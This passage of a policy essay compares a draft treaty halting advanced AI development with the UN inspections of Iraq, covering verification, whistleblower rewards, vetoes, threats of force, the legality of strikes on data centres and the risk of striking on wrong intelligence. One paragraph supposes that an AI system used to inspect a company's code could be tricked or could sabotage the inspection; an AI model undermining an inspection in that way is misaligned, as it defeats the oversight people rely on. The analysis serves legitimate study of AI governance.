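Daley wants inspections that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected state check what inspectors have collected, kept and passed on. UNSCOM could not have offered Iraq such checks, since by one account it did not know about all the listening equipment the United States had hidden among UNSCOM's equipment. Daley admits that it is still conjecture whether anyone could build such a system for AI and protect it from a hostile government.

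Some partial designs exist. In one that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a coded challenge to a randomly chosen chip. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which keeps the work private but proves very little in a data centre where most chips are lawfully busy serving customers.

Scher suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and report only whether the code broke the rules. Inspectors would need to know that the system had seen all the code, that nobody had tricked it and that it was not sabotaging the inspection. They could hardly ignore the risk of sabotage, even if it sounds far-fetched, because the treaty would exist because people distrust advanced AI.

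Security features built into the chips could do some of the inspectors' work automatically. Koopmanschap and Barten note that older chips lack such features, and leave open whether equipment attached from outside could substitute for them. The draft agreement therefore starts with inspectors who have continuous physical access, in the hope that chip features can replace some of them later. Governments would have to accept the most intrusive form of inspection in the first years, when they trusted each other least.

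Whistleblowers avoid much of this conflict, because a technician can report a secret data centre without revealing anything about the lawful ones. Scher would offer them money and extend asylum to their families. His model is a US financial regulator's scheme that gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Iraq's germ scientists expected their government to kill them if they talked, and a reward may not persuade someone in that position.

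Small sites are the hardest to detect with satellites and power records, and they are also the least likely to produce informants, because they employ few people. Automation could reduce their staff further. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. Inspectors could monitor those systems more closely than they could monitor people, and with fewer legal objections, but only in laboratories they knew about.

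## Would the threat of force work on the states that build AI?

The inspectors did not expect anyone to repeat the Iraqi arrangement. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a chapter of UNMOVIC's history of the inspections, notes that the Security Council imposed them as an enforcement measure at the end of a war. It calls the inspectors' power to go anywhere at any time "unlikely to be a blue print for future inspections".

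UNMOVIC had other reasons for caution. Inspections backed by threats work only if the permanent members of the Security Council stay united, because the inspected state will exploit any split. Even then, inspections depend on that state's cooperation. UNMOVIC would always prefer to start from cooperation, as the IAEA does.

In 1991 Iraq was defeated, embargoed and isolated. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have nuclear weapons and seats on the Security Council, and the draft agreement lets each block an inspection of its own territory.

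### Washington and Beijing can each refuse

Challenge inspections need the Executive Council's consensus, so if China suspected an undeclared data centre in Nevada, the United States could block an inspection by voting no. The draft provides no higher body to overrule that vote. Unlike Iraq, which needed other governments to protect it in the Security Council, the United States and China could protect themselves.

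The Council may also admit more members. Each new member would gain the same veto, so making the Council more representative would let more countries block challenge inspections on their own territory.

Scher and colleagues accept this because they think powerful states will join only if the agreement suits their interests. They also see an advantage in the consensus rule, because no single government could relax the limits under short-term pressure.

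The veto matters for the undeclared sites, but much of the monitoring needs no vote. Both countries would have inspectors in their declared data centres, and each country's intelligence services would watch the other, which could deter a good deal of cheating. UNMOVIC found that the mere presence of inspectors had discouraged Iraq from cheating. Iraq hid some missile projects in 1992 and 1993, stopped them once monitoring was working, and resumed banned missile work only while inspectors were away.

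If the United States believed that China was hiding such a site, it would have few good ways to force China to open it. Katzke and Futerman argue that attacking a nuclear-armed state's AI project risks a war between great powers. China would therefore have reason to doubt that the United States would bomb it over a modest violation. A threat of sanctions would be more believable, but China has a much larger economy than Iraq had, and its own chip industry.

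The most believable threat is probably to leave the agreement and resume training. Each government would then comply mainly because it wanted the other to comply. This reciprocity between equals is a real incentive, but it has little in common with what the Security Council did to Iraq.

Scher and colleagues mention options short of bombing that their draft does not adopt. The two governments could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's large clusters, or build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a member left. A government would be more likely to use a switch than a bomber, so the threat would be easier to believe. But the draft relies on an estimate that on-chip controls able to resist a competent state are two to five years away, and chips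 hidden before then would not have them.

### Smaller members and states outside the agreement

Coercive inspection is most likely to work on smaller members that import their chips. They have no vote on whether an inspection goes ahead, though they can reject individual inspectors. If Washington and Beijing both wanted to see a building in such a country, they could press it by cutting off its chips and much of its trade. UNMOVIC's condition of unity would be easier to meet with two governments than with five, and they might never need to mention force.

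That depends on the two agreeing. A government close to one of them could hope for its veto, much as Syria relied on Russia's. Some possible members, such as Britain, France and India, also have nuclear weapons, so not all of the smaller members would be easy to threaten.

States outside the agreement would have no duty to admit inspectors. The Council could ask them for information. If that and the ban on chip sales failed, the coalition would have to rely on intelligence and the threat of attack, without inspectors in the country, as the United States did with Iraq between 1999 and 2002.

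A state outside the agreement could join to escape the threat. But Washington and Beijing would then receive its register of large clusters, and a government that already feared an American attack might see this as handing over a list of targets.

Scher and colleagues think the halt must account for outsiders. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China halted too, but without worldwide enforcement, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

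Scher and colleagues give a discouraging example of pursuing a state that has left a treaty. The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, but Scher and colleagues concede that these did not stop its weapons programme. They also argue that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, so a penalty imposed after the first success would be too late.

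### The draft's safeguards and the failures in Iraq

Article XII includes several protections that Iraq lacked.

After 1997 Iraq could reasonably doubt that disarming would satisfy the United States, which wanted Saddam gone. The draft forbids members to use military action as a pretext for changing a government. This is better than having no such rule, but it covers only Protective Actions. A member could still fund an opposition movement or keep sanctions in place over other disputes, so the clause would not have prevented the Iraq Liberation Act.

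A ruler would also have to believe the promise. The February 2026 attack that killed Iran's supreme leader came two days after talks that both sides had agreed to continue, according to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*.

Iraq could do nothing to end the bombing of December 1998. The draft requires an attacker to state its conditions for stopping and to stop when the target meets them. This is the clearest improvement, but the attacker may wait to publish the conditions until the attack begins, or later if security requires it. A threatened government might therefore not learn what would have satisfied the attacker until after it had been bombed.

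The conditions also work best for a state that has something to surrender, such as hidden chips. A state with none is in the position of Iraq in 2003, which could not give up weapons that no longer existed. UNMOVIC calls proving the negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". The draft does let the attacker decide for itself that the threat has ended, which would help an attacker that wanted to stop but would not make a reluctant one do so.

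Governments never agreed on who could judge whether the attacks on Iraq were justified. Under the draft, the Executive Council would review a strike afterwards and could punish a member if the strike was unnecessary or disproportionate, for example by calling for sanctions or making the member give up AI hardware. This might make a smaller member more careful. But the veto would protect China here too, as well as the United States, which was the attacker in Iraq.

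The draft lets each member decide for itself whether to use force, the question that divided the Security Council over Iraq. This prevents a veto from blocking enforcement. But it also makes compliance a weaker assurance against attack, because a state must satisfy every member able to attack it.

The earlier model of compliance can show the effect. In that model, a state complies only if the value of what it gives up, V, is less than (p + a − 1) × P. Suppose a smaller member is hiding chips and the punishment P is 100. Each potential attacker has a 30% chance of striking if the state keeps the chips and a 5% chance if it gives them up. An attacker might strike in the second case through error or for reasons of its own. If n attackers decide independently, the chance p that at least one strikes a state that keeps its chips is 1 − 0.7^n, and the chance a that none strikes a state that gives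 them up is 0.95^n.

| Potential attackers (n) | Chance of punishment for defiance (p) | Chance of being left alone after complying (a) | Most the state will give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 41 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 61 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 57 |
| 20 | almost 1 | 0.36 | 36 |

A second or third attacker makes the treaty stronger, because the state can't count on all of them holding back. With these invented numbers, the benefit peaks at about six attackers. Beyond that, more attackers add little to the threat but continue to weaken the promise. Real governments would consult each other, and many would follow Washington or Beijing, so the effect would be weaker. The draft could reduce it further by requiring a second government to agree before any strike outside an emergency.

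### Is a forbidden training run an armed attack?

The draft justifies pre-emptive strikes as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Hood and Cormier (2026) set out the usual tests for self-defence in *‘All Options Are on the Table’*, a study of nuclear threats. An armed attack must have happened or be imminent, and the response must be necessary and proportionate.

Hood and Cormier's closest example to AI development is North Korea. After a North Korean nuclear test in 2016, the United States flew a nuclear-capable bomber over South Korea and announced that it was responding to the provocation. Hood and Cormier conclude that this was an unlawful threat, because the test was neither an armed attack on South Korea nor evidence that one was imminent. If testing a nuclear weapon does not meet that standard, training an AI model is unlikely to, especially as its developers may not intend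 to attack anybody.

Supporters of the draft could reply that it would be too late to defend against a superintelligence once it existed, so a threat should count as "imminent" when there is one last chance to prevent the harm. This is a serious argument for bombing a site close to completing a system that experts believe could kill everyone, but a much weaker one for bombing a site where a training run has just passed the draft's deliberately low limit of 10^24 FLOP.

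Threats of force can be illegal too. Hood and Cormier read the Charter as banning a credible threat that a state communicates to a specific target, unless carrying it out would be lawful. They do not count a general warning to the whole world. Article XII might therefore be acceptable, but a threat to bomb a particular building unless a government opens it would need a lawful basis. Coercive inspection depends on specific threats of this kind.

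Members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, so they might argue that every member had consented to such action. An accused member could answer that the action against it was improper and that the UN Charter overrides other treaties when they conflict with it. States outside the agreement would have made no such promise.

The Security Council could solve the problem by authorising force, as it did against Iraq in 1990, but any of its five permanent members could veto that. The Council would also have to find states willing to supply the forces. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that under Article 43 of the UN Charter, states were meant to sign agreements making forces available to the Council, but no state has ever signed one.

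*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes another legal argument for controlling AI, based on human rights. It argues that states already have duties to regulate AI with due care and to cooperate against the danger, and that people could test those duties before human rights tribunals. This could help a government defend a halt against legal challenges, but a duty to cooperate does not give one state a right to bomb another.

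Even a lawful war does not make every data centre a lawful target. Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, amid claims that commercial computing was helping to select military targets. Buzatu argues in *Bombing Clouds* (2026) that a commercial data centre supporting military AI may sometimes qualify as a military objective. That is harder to argue for a data centre that trains a forbidden model for a company.

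Such data centres also serve many people who have nothing to do with the dispute. According to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), some banks in the United Arab Emirates reported outages after the Iranian strikes, and an accidental fire at a Strasbourg data centre in 2021 took down more than 3.6 million web pages. Scher and colleagues expect that members could usually shut down a data centre without much collateral damage. That seems more plausible for a hidden site with no customers than for a commercial one.

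### Striking on wrong intelligence

Governments were confident in 2002 that Iraq had banned weapons, and they were wrong. Hidden data centres could produce many false alarms because they are rare and resemble other industrial buildings. Suppose an intelligence service examines 1,000 factories, two of which hide AI chips. If its method catches both but wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will report about 22 sites, and 20 of them will be false alarms. Inspectors could identify most of the false alarms by visiting the sites, but a member that acts alone can bomb a site without waiting for a visit.

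Believing that AI could cause extinction also lowers the amount of evidence that seems necessary to justify a strike. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. With about eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to an expected loss of 800 million lives if someone builds superintelligence. A leader who only compared expected deaths would approve a strike that killed 1,000 people if it had more than a one in 800,000 chance of preventing superintelligence that would otherwise be built. Adding a 1% risk of a war that killed 100 million people would raise the threshold only to about one in 800. Few people would call evidence that weak "credible", but the draft would at first leave that judgement to the attacker.

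If a strike was a mistake, the mistake might also go undetected. The error about Iraq came to light because the occupying armies could search the whole country. After a single airstrike, nobody might have access to the site, and wrecked chips would not show what they had been computing, so the attacker could sincerely believe it had prevented a disaster.

In *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains how Washington came to choose the war. He writes that before September 2001 the administration had several competing views of foreign policy, none of them dominant. One group had wanted to remove Saddam for years. The attacks of 11 September, in which Iraq had no part, made that group's worldview more convincing. The public had not been demanding an invasion until the administration began to argue for one.

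Shlegeris expects an AI disaster far short of extinction could have a similar effect. For example, a terrible misuse of AI might bring to power people who mainly worry about AI takeover, even if the disaster had little to do with takeover. They might choose bad policies or carry them out badly. He cites the decision to dismiss most of Iraq's army and government after the invasion. He also notes that the war's failure hurt the politicians who had supported it and helped its opponents.

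He says he is not an expert on the war, and one example cannot establish a pattern. One reader commented that a shock can also help the other side, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained an excellent model with less computing power. There were good arguments for responding with stricter export controls, but the reader thought the episode had strengthened people who wanted looser ones.

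Still, the argument applies fairly directly to the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues want measures ready for rapid adoption once world leaders become alarmed. A prepared text could keep those leaders from improvising, but if they adopted it in a panic, they would also be the first to interpret "credible evidence" and "last resort".

### Can fear and rewards replace defeat?

Proponents can reply that Iraq is a poor comparison because governments would join a moratorium for a different reason. Iraq accepted inspectors because it had lost a war, whereas Scher and colleagues expect states to support a halt because superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, including its builders. A government that believes this loses little by giving up its own project, so V in the model is close to zero or even negative. It might comply even if the threats and promises were weak.

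Katzke and Futerman suggest how two fearful governments could begin to cooperate without either having to defeat or threaten the other. One makes a credible commitment to hold back if the other does. If the other also prefers restraint to a race, it can safely make the same commitment.

This reply depends on a fear that does not yet exist on the necessary scale, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Even agreement that a technology is dangerous may not be enough. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret germ weapons programme until the early 1990s.

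Fear can also make a coalition's promise to relent less believable. A frightened coalition is more likely to carry out its threats but harder to convince that a suspected state has stopped. It could keep up the pressure for years over small doubts about a few thousand missing chips, and the state might conclude, as Iraq did, that nothing it did would be enough to end the pressure.

Proponents also reply that members would keep the benefits of civilian AI and could still develop specialised systems for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues present this access as a reason to join. Iraq could hope for sanctions relief only after it had disarmed, but under the draft a member would have access from the start and lose it only if it cheated or left. For a smaller country that imports its chips, this is a much better bargain than Iraq had.

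The reward offers less to the United States and China, which already have chips and models and would be giving up the chance to build better ones. It also leaves countries with the equipment they would need to cheat. Scher and colleagues admit that a country with working data centres might break out of the agreement quickly, leaving others little time to stop it. They estimate that building the necessary infrastructure might take a decade or more without the existing chips and the industry that makes them. They decided against destroying the chips because they think inspectors can track them and because the world would lose the use of today's AI.
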